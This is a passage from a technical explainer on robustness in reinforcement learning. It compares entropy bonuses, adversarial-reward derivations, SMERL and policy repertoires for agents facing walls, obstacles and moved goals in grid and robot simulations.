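Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of discounted time the agent spends in state $s$, so the values add up to 1. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025), a method for maximising state entropy, uses the same definition. With $S$ states, state entropy is at most $\log S$. For both policy entropy and state entropy, the agent maximises its expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy, where $\alpha$ is also called the temperature. Policy entropy is averaged over the states the agent visits.

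Four policies that all cross the empty eight-by-eight grid in fourteen moves show how the two entropies differ:

- The fixed staircase always goes right, down, right, down.
- The jittering staircase tosses a coin at each diagonal cell, then goes either right and down or down and right to the next diagonal cell.
- The edge policy tosses one coin at the start, then follows either the top and right edges or the left and bottom edges.
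- The coin-tossing policy from earlier tosses in every cell until it reaches the bottom row or the last column.

| Policy | Average policy entropy | State entropy | Success with one random closed cell | Success with a six-cell wall, gaps at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed staircase | 0 | 2.71 | 79% | 0% |
| Jittering staircase | 0.33 | 3.03 | 90% | 0% |
| Edge policy | 0.05 | 3.31 | 81% | 100% |
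| Coin-tossing | 0.52 | 3.87 | 97% | 100% |

The jittering staircase has more than six times the policy entropy of the edge policy, but less state entropy. It handles single closed cells better because it can step around most of them, but it fails against every wall because it always returns to the diagonal. The edge policy gets past every wall, although a fixed route along one edge would too. Having a second route helps only if something blocks an edge.

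Policy entropy can also spread an agent over whole routes. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that the best policy under a policy-entropy bonus takes each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. All 3,432 shortest routes on the bare grid have the same return, so this policy would take each of them equally often. If one route is clearly better, as in MiniGrid, where every turn uses a step, a small bonus leaves the agent near that route. The single dominant trajectory that Ashlag and colleagues associate with policy entropy therefore depends on the task and the bonus coefficient.

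### An adversary that edits the reward

An agent trained with an entropy bonus is in effect trained against an adversary that changes the reward. Eysenbach and Levine showed this for policy entropy in 2019, and Ashlag and colleagues proved the corresponding result for state entropy.

Let $x(s)$ be the amount the adversary takes from the agent's average reward in state $s$, with negative values for additions. Its budget $\epsilon$ limits these changes through

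$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s e^{x(s)/\alpha}\Big)\le\epsilon.$$

Because of the exponential, large cuts use a disproportionate share of the budget, and adding reward in one state frees some of the budget for cuts in another. The adversary's objective is to maximise the agent's average loss, $\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,x(s)$.

A slightly larger cut in state $s$ gains the adversary an amount proportional to $d^\pi(s)$ and uses budget in proportion to $e^{x(s)/\alpha}$. At the optimum the ratio of gain to cost must be the same in every state, so $e^{x(s)/\alpha}$ is proportional to $d^\pi(s)$. Spending the whole budget then fixes the constant:

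$$x(s)=\alpha\log\big(S\,d^\pi(s)\big)+\epsilon.$$

The adversary cuts the reward in states with more than an equal share of the agent's time, and, if $\epsilon$ is 0, adds reward in states with less. Averaging $x(s)$ over the occupancy gives the agent's loss:

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,x(s)=\alpha\big(\log S-\mathcal{H}(d^\pi)\big)+\epsilon.$$

Since $\log S$ and $\epsilon$ do not depend on the policy, maximising the worst-case reward is the same as maximising the nominal reward plus $\alpha$ times the state entropy. Both rewards are per-step averages because the occupancies are shares.

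Suppose a task has two states, the agent spends 0.9 of its time in one and 0.1 in the other, $\alpha$ is 1, and the budget is 0. The adversary subtracts $\log 1.8=0.588$ from the reward in the first state and adds $-\log 0.2=1.609$ to the reward in the second. The agent loses $0.9\times0.588-0.1\times1.609=0.368$ per step. If it split its time equally, it would lose nothing.

The formula for the worst-case reward in Ashlag and colleagues' paper appears to omit the constant $\alpha\log S$. In this example, the printed formula would add 0.105 to the reward in the first state and 2.303 to the reward in the second, raising the agent's average reward by 0.325. The return in their theorem includes the constant and agrees with the derivation above.

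The coefficient $\alpha$ determines what kind of change the budget permits. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, no state may lose more than $\epsilon$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the average change over all states is limited to $\epsilon$. With two states and a budget of 0.5, the adversary can take at most 0.5 from each state in the first limit. In the second limit, it can take 1 from one state and nothing from the other, or take 3 from one and add 2 to the other. A large $\alpha$ therefore lets the adversary concentrate its changes in one place, which is closer to the effect of moving a goal.

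Ashlag and colleagues prove that the set of permitted rewards grows with $\alpha$, but in 2021 Eysenbach and Levine reported that, for policy entropy, the set shrinks as the temperature rises. The results differ because the two papers count the budget differently. Eysenbach and Levine sum the exponentials over actions without dividing by the number of actions, $A$, so an unchanged reward already uses $\alpha\log A$ of the budget, an amount that rises with $\alpha$. In Ashlag and colleagues' version, an unchanged reward uses none of the budget.

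For policy entropy, the same derivation with the averaged budget gives a reward cut of $\alpha\log(A\,\pi(a\mid s))+\epsilon$ for action $a$ in state $s$. The adversary cuts the reward most for the agent's most likely action in each state, however often the agent visits that state. With state entropy, it cuts the reward most in the states the agent visits most often. Ashlag and colleagues describe these as local and global information about the agent's behaviour, respectively.

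A larger set of rewards does not necessarily protect against more problems. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that many rewards in such a set rank all policies in the same order. In their two-state example, both actions lead to the same next state, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the ranking unchanged. Removing such duplicates makes the best worst-case return easier to find without changing it. When the walking robot Walker2d was trained with shifted rewards, their method raised its return under the true reward from about −260 to −188.

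Randomness can also help when there is no adversary. Suppose one of two routes is open, and the agent believes with probability 0.9 that it is the left one but forgets each failed attempt before trying again. If it always goes left, it never succeeds when the right route is the open one. Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 analysis shows that the agent minimizes its average number of attempts by choosing each route in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is open, so it should go left 75 per cent of the time. It then needs 1.6 attempts on average. An agent that remembers its failures needs only 1.1, because it can try left first and then right.

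### Whether the guarantees for changed dynamics include walls

A wall changes the transitions, so the results on rewards do not apply to it directly. Both research teams also derived lower bounds on the return when the dynamics change.

Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 bound applies to an adversary that replaces the nominal transition probabilities $p$ with $\tilde p$. For a task with finitely many states and actions, its budget is

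$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{a',s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\Big]\le\epsilon,$$

where the expectation is over episodes of $T$ steps in the nominal environment. The adversary chooses its change independently at each time step. This freedom does not exclude a wall, because the adversary could choose the same change every time. The ratio does exclude it. If a move that always worked becomes impossible, $p$ is 1 and $\tilde p$ is 0, so the ratio is infinite and no finite budget is enough. The sum includes every action available in a visited state, even those the agent never takes. A wall can therefore be in the set only if the agent never stands next to it in the nominal environment, and such a wall would not have affected the agent anyway.

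In one of the paper's examples, a task with Gaussian noise in the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine calculate that the adversary must increase the noise, because the penalty is infinite if the variance stays the same. By that calculation, even the unchanged environment is outside the set. A wall instead reduces noise, because a blocked move has a certain outcome.

Eysenbach and Levine's theorem also requires the agent to train on a different reward, which is $1/T$ times the logarithm of the original reward, plus a term for the randomness of the dynamics. They stress that the bonus for random actions does not make an agent robust for the reward it trains on.

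Ashlag and colleagues measure the change by its effect on occupancy. Let $d_P$ be the policy's occupancy in the nominal environment and $d_{\tilde P}$ its occupancy after the change. The adversary must satisfy

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s\Big(\frac{d_P(s)}{d_{\tilde P}(s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big)\le\epsilon,$$

and the average reward per step is then at least

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log r]-\alpha\big(\log S-\mathcal{H}(d_P)\big)-\epsilon\Big).$$

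More state entropy raises this bound. But if a wall closes a cell that the policy used to visit, $d_{\tilde P}$ is 0 there and the ratio is again infinite. The more widely a policy spreads over the cells, the fewer walls the set contains. The coin-tossing policy visits all 64 cells, so its set contains no walls.

A barrier that occasionally lets the agent through can be in the set, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose a policy spends equal time in all 64 cells, and the barrier cuts its time in six of them to a hundredth of what it was, spreading the rest evenly over the other cells. With $\alpha=1$, the budget must be at least 2.3, which reduces the guaranteed reward to about a tenth. If the time in those six cells falls to a ten-thousandth, the guarantee falls to about a thousandth.

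The logarithm of the reward is also a problem. In MiniGrid the reward is 0 until the agent reaches the goal, and $\log 0$ is minus infinity, so the bound shows only that the return is at least 0. Pusher's rewards are penalties, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Adding a constant to every reward would make the formula usable, but the experiments do not test that version. The experiments go beyond the theorems in both their obstacles and their rewards.

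Ashlag and colleagues also show that adding policy entropy to state entropy lowers their bound for the same set of changes. The exponents of the two bounds differ by $\alpha$ times the gap between $\log A$ and the average policy entropy. They do not claim that the bound is tight, so agents with both bonuses do not necessarily perform worse. In their experiments, policy entropy often helped.

A further theorem shows that the guarantee can be exact only if the bonus depends on the reward. Suppose the robust return under changed dynamics always equalled the nominal return plus a bonus that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics. If every state gives the same reward $c$, the agent averages $c$ per step under any dynamics, so the bonus must be 0. Since the bonus does not depend on the reward, it must be 0 in every other task too. The bonus in Kumar and colleagues' formula does depend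 on the reward, through the state values.

Spreading out may also help against a wall for a simpler reason: the wall doesn't change episodes that would never have touched it. If 30 per cent of a policy's episodes in the nominal environment succeed without entering the wall's cells, the policy succeeds at least 30 per cent of the time once the wall is up. This holds for complete blockages and requires no budget. But it depends on how whole episodes are distributed over routes, which state entropy measures only indirectly. A single winding path to the goal can cross 63 of the grid's 64 cells. Its state entropy is 4.13, higher than the coin-tossing policy's 3.87, but closing any one cell along it stops the agent.

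### Experiments with obstacles

Eysenbach and Levine used the Pusher task for the puck-pushing test described earlier, in which only the agent with a bonus for random actions often got around the barrier. Both agents ran the same code, but that agent had a policy-entropy coefficient of 0.01, while the other had a coefficient of 0.00001 to represent ordinary training. The barrier was three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, across the line from the puck to the goal. Each agent ran 100 episodes from a fixed starting state.

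They also ran a navigation task in which the agent receives a large penalty for entering certain regions. The agent with the entropy bonus acted almost predictably near those regions and more randomly afterwards. When an L-shaped obstacle was added in the test, this agent often found a way around it, while the ordinary agent always collided with it. Adding independent noise to the ordinary agent's actions could get it past the obstacle, but also sent it into the penalized regions. The benefit therefore depends on where the agent acts randomly.

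Brief changes and adversarial changes gave similar results. When Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest coefficient coped with large displacements. In a peg-insertion task, they used an optimiser to find the worst position for the hole. Agents with and without the bonus succeeded almost every time after small shifts, but only the agent with the bonus succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres. Neither could handle larger shifts.

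Ashlag and colleagues compared agents trained with no bonus, with a policy entropy bonus, and with a state entropy bonus combined with some policy entropy. They trained 25 agents of each kind from different random seeds and tested each for 200 episodes. For each bonus, they chose the largest coefficient that lowered performance in the nominal environment by less than 5 per cent. This is fairer than using the same coefficient for all agents, because the two entropies are on different scales.

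The MiniGrid agents trained in an empty eight-by-eight grid and received a reward only for reaching the goal. Ashlag and colleagues then tested them with three changes:

| Change in MiniGrid | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long wall | A vertical wall of six cells in a random column, other than the first or last | State entropy clearly best |
| Scattered blocks | Seven random cells closed, other than the start and goal | Both bonuses better than none, policy entropy slightly ahead |
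| Moved goal | The goal in a random cell other than the start | Policy entropy better than none, state entropy better still |

The results cover every episode length up to the maximum. An agent that moves at random is more likely to reach the goal if it has more time, so a comparison at a single length could depend on the length chosen. State entropy helped most when the goal was moved far from its old position.

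These results fit the comparison of the jittering staircase and the edge policy, but the position of the wall makes them harder to interpret. The wall fills positions 1 to 6 of its column, which would seal off the goal in MiniGrid's usual numbering, where the outer wall is counted. The grid therefore probably has eight by eight free cells, with a gap at each end of the wall, as in the table above. If so, and if the agent starts facing east as in the standard room, the fastest route in the empty grid follows the top edge and turns once, so it gets past every wall. An agent that had learned this route exactly would not need another. The agents without a bonus did much worse than those with state entropy, so many of them must have learned slower routes through the middle. Part of the advantage of state entropy could then come from making agents use the edges, where the gaps are.

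Pusher provides a second test without those gaps. Ashlag and colleagues placed three blocks, each the same width as Eysenbach and Levine's, corner to corner to form a diagonal barrier about 13 centimetres long. An episode succeeded if the puck ended within 0.1 of the goal. Agents with state entropy succeeded substantially more often than those with policy entropy alone or no bonus.

This result can be consistent with the 2021 experiment, in which policy entropy alone got agents around similar blocks. Eysenbach and Levine compared policy entropy only with ordinary training, so policy entropy may help and state entropy may help more. The experiments also used different training algorithms and put the blocks in different positions. Eysenbach and Levine found that only fairly large coefficients made agents robust, while the 5 per cent rule may have kept Ashlag and colleagues' policy-entropy agents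 less random. Testing both bonuses over a range of coefficients on the same obstacle would separate these explanations.

The state-entropy agents also received a policy-entropy bonus, which could have caused some of their robustness. Training with state entropy alone was unstable, so Ashlag and colleagues took an agent trained with both bonuses and trained it for another 2 million steps without the policy-entropy bonus. Its actions became much less random, but its return, state entropy and success against the obstacle stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the agent no longer needed random actions to get past the obstacle, although it may have needed them to learn its routes.

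On Pusher, success against the obstacle rose with the state-entropy coefficient and then levelled off. Ashlag and colleagues relate this to their theorem that the set grows with $\alpha$. However, that theorem concerns rewards, and the result also fits a simpler explanation, that spreading out further adds little once an agent uses several separate routes.

None of these obstacle tests includes an adversarially trained agent, so they do not test the claim in Ashlag and colleagues' abstract about standard robust methods. Eysenbach and Levine compared their entropy bonus with Tessler and colleagues' two action-robust methods, but on changed body masses. With a large coefficient, the bonus did at least as well as those methods. The obstacle tests also do not include agents trained on random layouts. Comparing against such agents would show how much a designer gains when they can guess the kind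 of obstacle.

### Estimating the spread from a few episodes

An agent can calculate its policy entropy directly, because it knows the probabilities of its own actions. It does not know its occupancy, so it has to estimate it from the places it has visited. Ashlag and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour estimate. For each visited point $y_i$, the algorithm finds the $k$-th nearest of the other visited points, $y_i^{k}$, and pays the agent an extra reward of

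$$\log\big(\lVert y_i-y_i^{k}\rVert+1\big).$$

Points in crowded regions receive a smaller bonus than isolated points because their neighbours are closer. The bonus starts out large and shrinks during training, so the agent explores widely at first and gives more weight to the task later.

The designer must choose which coordinates to measure spread over. In MiniGrid, Ashlag and colleagues used the agent's position and heading, and in Pusher only the two coordinates of the puck. With $n$ trajectories and $D$ coordinates, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/D}$, so halving it takes $2^D$ times as many trajectories. That is a factor of 4 for the puck's two coordinates and more than 8 million for all 23 of Pusher's inputs. The choice also affects what the agent learns. Choosing the puck's position leads the agent to vary the puck's path, which is what the test obstacle blocks.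 The designer therefore still has to guess which kind of movement an obstacle will obstruct, though not where the obstacle will be.

The number of episodes per estimate also matters because the edge policy takes only one of its two routes in any single episode. An estimate from one episode therefore scores it the same as a fixed route. The chance that both routes appear is 50 per cent with two episodes and 87.5 per cent with four. A single-episode estimate also favours the winding path through 63 cells. Ashlag and colleagues describe the same problem on a two-by-six grid, where a fixed path that takes the longest way to the goal scores highest.

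An experiment on Pusher tested the effect of group size by dividing each batch of 32 episodes into groups, estimating the entropy within each group, and tuning the coefficient separately for each size. With small groups, state entropy could do worse against the obstacle than policy entropy. With groups of four, the confidence range for state entropy still included policy entropy's average. Performance in the nominal environment hardly changed with group size, so testing only there would not reveal the missing protection.

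Lee and colleagues explain that it is difficult to estimate a policy's spread from old episodes. These come from earlier versions of the policy, so their spread may differ from that of the current one. A collection of fixed routes, each from a different stage of training, would look diverse even if the current agent uses only one. Weighting the old episodes to correct for this gives very noisy estimates when episodes are long. SEMDICE instead uses old data to optimise the occupancy itself. Lee and colleagues tested it on small tasks and as preparation for learning new ones, but did not place obstacles in the way of a finished policy.

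### When varied behaviour adds risk

An entropy bonus can also make rare disasters more likely. Suppose one route always returns 10, and another returns 20 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, for an average of 9.8. An agent without the bonus takes the safe route. With a policy-entropy coefficient of 1, the agent takes the risky route 45 per cent of the time because the averages are close. Its average return falls only from 10 to 9.91, but the average over its worst 1 per cent of episodes falls from 10 to about −445.

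Ashlag and colleagues prove that this loss can be made arbitrarily large, for any coefficient and for either kind of entropy. Their theorem uses conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The entropy-regularised agent responds to risk if the possible damage lowers the average reward enough, as in Eysenbach and Levine's navigation task, where it became more predictable near the low-reward regions. But a route that usually earns a high reward and occasionally destroys the robot may have almost the same average as a safe one, and the entropy bonus then rewards the agent for using both.

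## Keeping several solutions and switching between them

An agent trained with an entropy bonus can learn several routes, but if it picks among them at random, it may keep picking a blocked one. Because a wall stays in place, an agent with a memory can rule out the blocked route and try another. If noise is instead redrawn at every step, a failed move carries no information about the next one.

Suppose five routes lead to the goal, but only one is open. The agent does not know which one, and it returns to the start after each failure. The table gives its chance of success when the same route stays open throughout, and when the open route is chosen at random before every attempt.

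| Strategy | First attempt | Within five attempts, same route open | Within five attempts, open route redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| A random route each time | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| Each route in turn | 20% | 100% | 67% |

If the same route stays open, the random agent needs five attempts on average and the agent that tries each route in turn needs three. If the open route changes every time, remembering past attempts doesn't help, and even the agent that always takes the same route does as well as the others.

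Spatial correlation can shorten the search, as with the vertical wall on the grid. If a wall blocks a corridor shared by four of the five routes, one failure there rules out all four, so the agent needs at most two attempts.

Ruling out routes is harder when walls and noise occur together. Suppose an attempt on the open route fails half the time because of noise. After one failure on the first route, the probability that it is the open one falls from 20 to 11 per cent, while the probability for each of the others rises to 22 per cent. The agent should try the others next but not rule out the first route permanently.

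### An unknown layout as a hidden state

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) explains in general terms why memory helps. An agent that has trained on limited data cannot tell which of many possible environments it is in. The environment stays fixed for the episode, so its identity acts as a hidden part of the state. The task is therefore partially observed even if the agent sees its own position perfectly, and the best policy generally depends on what has happened so far.

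They illustrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps seeing the same picture until it guesses correctly. When an agent trained in the standard way guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated that guess forever. A version that tried the labels in order of confidence did much better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well in training. The best memoryless policy picks labels randomly, with probabilities set by the same square-root rule that Eysenbach and Levine derived for choosing between routes.

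The best action under uncertainty can also be one that no informed agent would take. Suppose the agent loses 20 steps on each blocked route it tries, and a 10-step detour takes it to a lookout where it can see which route is open. Trying the routes in turn wastes 40 steps on average, so the agent should go to the lookout. An agent that already knew the open route would skip the lookout in all five layouts, so training for the best return in any single layout never teaches the agent to go there.

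Ghosh and colleagues also prove that policies made random by general-purpose methods, such as an entropy bonus, can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, and a uniform bonus doesn't change with that uncertainty.

A practical method called LEEP trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with the combined policy. On new levels of four video games, it beat a standard agent with an entropy bonus on three and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell below that of an untrained policy, and LEEP avoided this. But LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so it handles uncertainty by acting randomly instead of ruling out options it has tried. LEEP also learns from many layouts, whereas an agent trained only in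 an empty room has no data about walls, so the designer has to supply any expectation of them.

### How SMERL trains several policies at once

An agent can also adapt between episodes. Each policy can be simple and memoryless, because a separate procedure records which policies have failed. This approach requires a fresh start after each failure, and every failed trial uses up a whole episode.

SMERL works this way. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, a different team from the Kumar and colleagues who studied shared budgets, wanted a set of policies $\Pi$ that solves

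$$\max_{\Pi}\ \min_{M'}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ R_{M'}(\pi),$$

where $M'$ is the changed environment. Compared with the usual robust objective, there is an extra maximisation at the end, because the agent picks a policy after the environment has changed. Operations researchers call the same arrangement K-adaptability. In *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization* (2017), a planner fixes $K$ plans in advance and uses the best one once the uncertain quantity is known. For the five routes, any four plans have a worst-case success rate of 0, and all five together have a rate of 100 per cent.

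SMERL cannot solve this problem directly, because it trains only in the nominal environment. It instead looks for policies that differ from each other and all do well there. Training has four steps:

1. An ordinary agent trains first, and its return serves as an estimate of the best possible return $R^*$.
2. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a number $z$, for example from 1 to 5, and keeps it fixed. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ takes $z$ as an extra input, so one neural network holds five policies.
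3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess $z$ from the states the agent visits. Its estimated probability of the correct number is $q(z\mid s)$.
4. If the return of the episode is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$, the agent receives a diversity reward of $\alpha\,[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)]$ at each step on top of the task reward. Otherwise it receives only the task reward.

With five policies, $p(z)$ is 0.2. The term in brackets is $\log 5=1.61$ in a state that only one policy visits, if the discriminator assigns that policy a probability of 1, and 0 in a state that all five visit equally often. The agent therefore gains by taking a different path for each $z$, as long as the path still earns nearly the full return.

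After the environment changes, the agent runs each policy for one episode and keeps the policy with the highest return, without further training.

### The walls that SMERL's definition covers

Kumar and colleagues define the changed environments that SMERL should handle as those whose best policy earns at least $R^*-\varepsilon$ in the nominal environment and produces the same trajectories in both. A wall across one route meets both conditions if another route is nearly as good and never touches the wall.

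The second condition excludes changes in gravity and slips that can happen anywhere, because both alter every trajectory. SMERL's definition is therefore almost the opposite of a small ball around the nominal kernel, which includes slips but excludes walls.

Walls that force a long detour fail the first condition. If the start is in the top left corner of the eight-by-eight grid and the goal is in the top right, the direct route takes seven moves and returns 0.941. In most of the experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 10 per cent of the best return, which is 0.094 here. A wall across an inner column with its only gap in row 6 adds ten moves and lowers the return by 0.090, so it just meets the definition. With the gap in row 7, the detour adds twelve moves and lowers the return by 0.107, so the wall falls outside the definition. A policy that took this longer detour in training would get no diversity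 reward, and the task reward would push it back towards shorter routes.

A larger $\varepsilon$ would allow longer detours, but of the three values tried on one of the robots (10, 20 and 30 per cent), 10 per cent gave the most robust policies.

The number of policies also limits SMERL. The proof assumes at least as many values of $z$ as there are nearly optimal deterministic policies, and in the corner-to-corner grid the shortest routes alone number 3,432. With five fixed routes, SMERL could get through the one-gap wall for at most five of the eight gap positions.

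### Obstacles, forces and failed motors in the 2020 tests

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, which had to reach a goal position, and Walker and Hopper, which had to move at a target speed. They made three kinds of change:

- an obstacle on the path, up to 0.6 high,
- a force on one joint from step 10 to step 15, of up to 1,900 for HalfCheetah and 190 for the other two,
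- a failure of four motors on HalfCheetah, or two on the others, starting at step 10 and lasting up to 100 steps.

On all nine combinations, SMERL was at least as robust as ordinary agents trained with one policy or with five. Adding the diversity reward regardless of the return worked better than SMERL for Walker's motor failures and somewhat better for its obstacles. Every method failed on most tasks when the changes were large. The results are averages over three training runs, with methods that were current in 2020.

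The paper's tables for obstacles and forces list all five SMERL policies from a single training run, so readers can see how much switching contributed. Higher returns are better, including for HalfCheetah, where they are negative.

| Change | Best return without the change | Same policy after the change | Best of the five after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, obstacle 0.5 | −72.3 | −68.5 | −68.5 |
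| Walker, obstacle 0.5 | 894.2 | 454.1 | 479.3 |
| Hopper, obstacle 0.5 | 663.9 | 528.3 | 562.3 |
| HalfCheetah, force 900 | −72.3 | −1,282.5 | −1,238.3 |
| Walker, force 90 | 894.2 | 34.6 | 122.2 |
| Hopper, force 90 | 663.9 | 191.0 | 635.2 |

Switching helped little against the tallest obstacles in the tables. It helped more at some lower heights (631.5 against 514.1 for Hopper at 0.3), but on HalfCheetah the same policy was best at every height. Switching helped most when a force was applied to Hopper. The force lasts only a few steps, but it comes at the same moment in every episode, so an agent that tries a policy in one episode can learn how it will cope in the next, as it can with a fixed obstacle.

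The obstacles also differ from a wall in a room, because all three bodies move in a vertical plane and must go over an obstacle rather than around it. The tests therefore compare ways of moving along one path, whereas SMERL's motivating example is a choice among paths. A separate navigation task was closer to that example. Six SMERL policies took distinct paths across an open square, while nearly all of the ordinary agent's paths were straight. However, the paper reports no success rates with a wall in place.

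One of the comparison agents was RARL, which trains against an adversary that applies forces. It was more robust than the ordinary single-policy agent to forces and motor failures, but less robust to obstacles. This is the most direct evidence discussed so far that robustness from adversarial training can fail to carry over to obstacles.

However, the methods did not all get the same number of trials. SMERL and the other five-policy methods tried each policy once and kept the best, while RARL and the ordinary single-policy agent had only one policy to try. RARL had five times as many training steps because it learned more slowly, but extra training doesn't let it try another policy after the environment has changed. Ordinary agents with five policies beat those with one in every test except HalfCheetah with obstacles, so some of SMERL's lead over RARL probably comes just from picking the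 best of five policies.

The comparison between RARL and the ordinary single-policy agent avoids this problem, and it provides the evidence against RARL on obstacles. However, it is based on three runs per method, and the two agents used different learning algorithms. The researchers had also tuned both RARL and SMERL on a HalfCheetah obstacle, so both methods had some preparation for obstacles. A fairer test of adversarial training would train five separate RARL agents and allow the same five trials.

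Later papers found weaknesses in SMERL's reward rule. According to *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022), the diversity reward may never switch on if a high return is hard to reach, which leaves SMERL with a single strategy. In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022), two versions of SMERL adapted better to small changes than methods that always add the diversity reward, but not necessarily to extreme ones. On a task with a trap in the robot's way, neither version found a way around it, while the other methods eventually did.

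### Repertoires of thousands of behaviours

Trying every option works for five policies but not for thousands. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) solved this for a six-legged robot by using the similarity between its gaits. They described each gait by the share of time each leg touches the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives $5^6=15{,}625$ possible combinations. Before deployment, they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination and found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

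When the robot's speed drops, it tests the gait with the most promising prediction and measures how fast it actually walks. A statistical model (a Gaussian process) then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar ones. If a gait that relies on a broken leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg fall too. The robot stops testing when a gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

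A hand-designed gait moved the undamaged physical robot at 0.24 metres per second, but only at about 0.04 after damage such as a missing or unpowered leg. With the repertoire, the damaged robot reached median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24, and needed a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. This damage is persistent but has no location, because a broken leg moves with the robot. The same method could in principle handle walls if the designer described each behaviour by its route, since nearby routes tend to fail together.

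A repertoire needs only some of its policies to be robust. *AutoQD* (2025), a method that generates its behaviour descriptions automatically, counts how many policies keep at least 90 or 70 per cent of the original best return after the robot's mass changes. Many fail, as its designers expected, so an average over the whole repertoire would understate its value, provided the agent can find a suitable policy with little searching.

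### Obstacle tests since 2024

In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy to produce a requested behaviour, such as a given average foot height, while earning as much reward as it can. They compared two versions of the method with SMERL and several repertoire methods, over ten training runs each. The version with a learned model of its environment cleared higher hurdles than any other method. The version without one kept a return above 5,000 when the humanoid's left knee motor failed completely. Results on the other tests were mixed, with at least one repertoire method slightly ahead in the gravity test and in the friction test.

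In their test with a wall, a second agent learned to steer a four-legged robot around the wall by choosing among the behaviours. It did significantly better with these behaviours than with those from other methods, so they are useful for learning to avoid a known wall. But because the agent trained with the wall in place, the test does not measure how the robot copes with a wall it meets for the first time.

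A closer match is the fence experiment of Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025), in *Dual-Force*. A simulated four-legged robot stands in front of a box 0.2 metres high and has to reach a point behind it, by climbing over or by going round on either side. The method learns only from recorded data. It describes each skill by its average velocities and rewards the skill according to its distance $\ell$ from the most similar other skill:

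$$\tfrac12\,\ell^2-\tfrac15\,\frac{\ell^5}{\ell_0^3}.$$

This expression rises until $\ell=\ell_0$ and then falls, so the skills move apart up to a distance the designer chooses. A separate term keeps them close to a recorded expert's behaviour.

The test added fences 0.6 metres high that partly blocked the left side, the right side or both. Several skills outperformed a policy trained to imitate the expert when one side was blocked, but the best skills only matched it when both were. This is what one would expect if the advantage comes from having another way round, although the expert had also used all three ways past the box. Kolev and colleagues ran every skill 30 times in each setting and did not test how a robot would find the right skill.

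The same problem affects other comparisons. *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (2024) tests humanoids on hurdles of up to 50 centimetres by trying all their skills and scoring only the best. A method with more skills gets more attempts, and failed attempts don't lower its score.

### How many policies to keep, and when to switch

Two papers from 2026 study the size of the set itself. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) assumes that somebody identifies the environment shortly before deployment. Preparing a small set of policies beforehand is more practical than computing the best policy at that point, because people may need to check and approve policies well in advance.

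Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent choose among prepared policies as it learns about its environment. They judge a set of policies by its worst-case regret, which is the most that the set's best policy for an environment can fall short of a policy made for that environment. A set containing all five routes has a regret of 0. But this measure doesn't count the failed attempts before the agent finds the open route, which average two.

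They also prove that checking whether a set of policies meets a given regret limit is very hard in general, even with an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set. The Bellman recursion can compute a single policy's worst-case return, but checking a set requires finding an environment where all its policies do badly, and each may do badly in different environments. As before, a short list of layouts avoids the difficulty, since five policies and eight gap positions need only 40 evaluations.

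Choosing a solution between episodes does not help if the wall appears halfway through the only attempt. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such cases, in which a robot arm's surroundings change once during a task. Each test compares two runs with identical actions up to the change, which occurs in only one of them, so later differences can be traced to it. The eight types of change include constraints on the arm's path.

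*RoboAda* (2026) adapts existing robot policies without retraining them. It keeps a list of hypotheses about what has changed in the robot's physics, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as the robot acts. This is the same reasoning as in the version of the five-route example with bad luck, where a failure made one route less likely without ruling it out. The robot could infer a wall this way only if a wall were among its hypotheses.

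## When the goal moves instead of the walls

Moving the goal changes which place earns the reward but, unlike moving a wall, doesn't change the transition kernel, which determines where the agent's actions lead. An agent that doesn't react to the move therefore follows the paths it learned in training. A tester can use those paths to calculate the agent's return for any new goal position without running it again.

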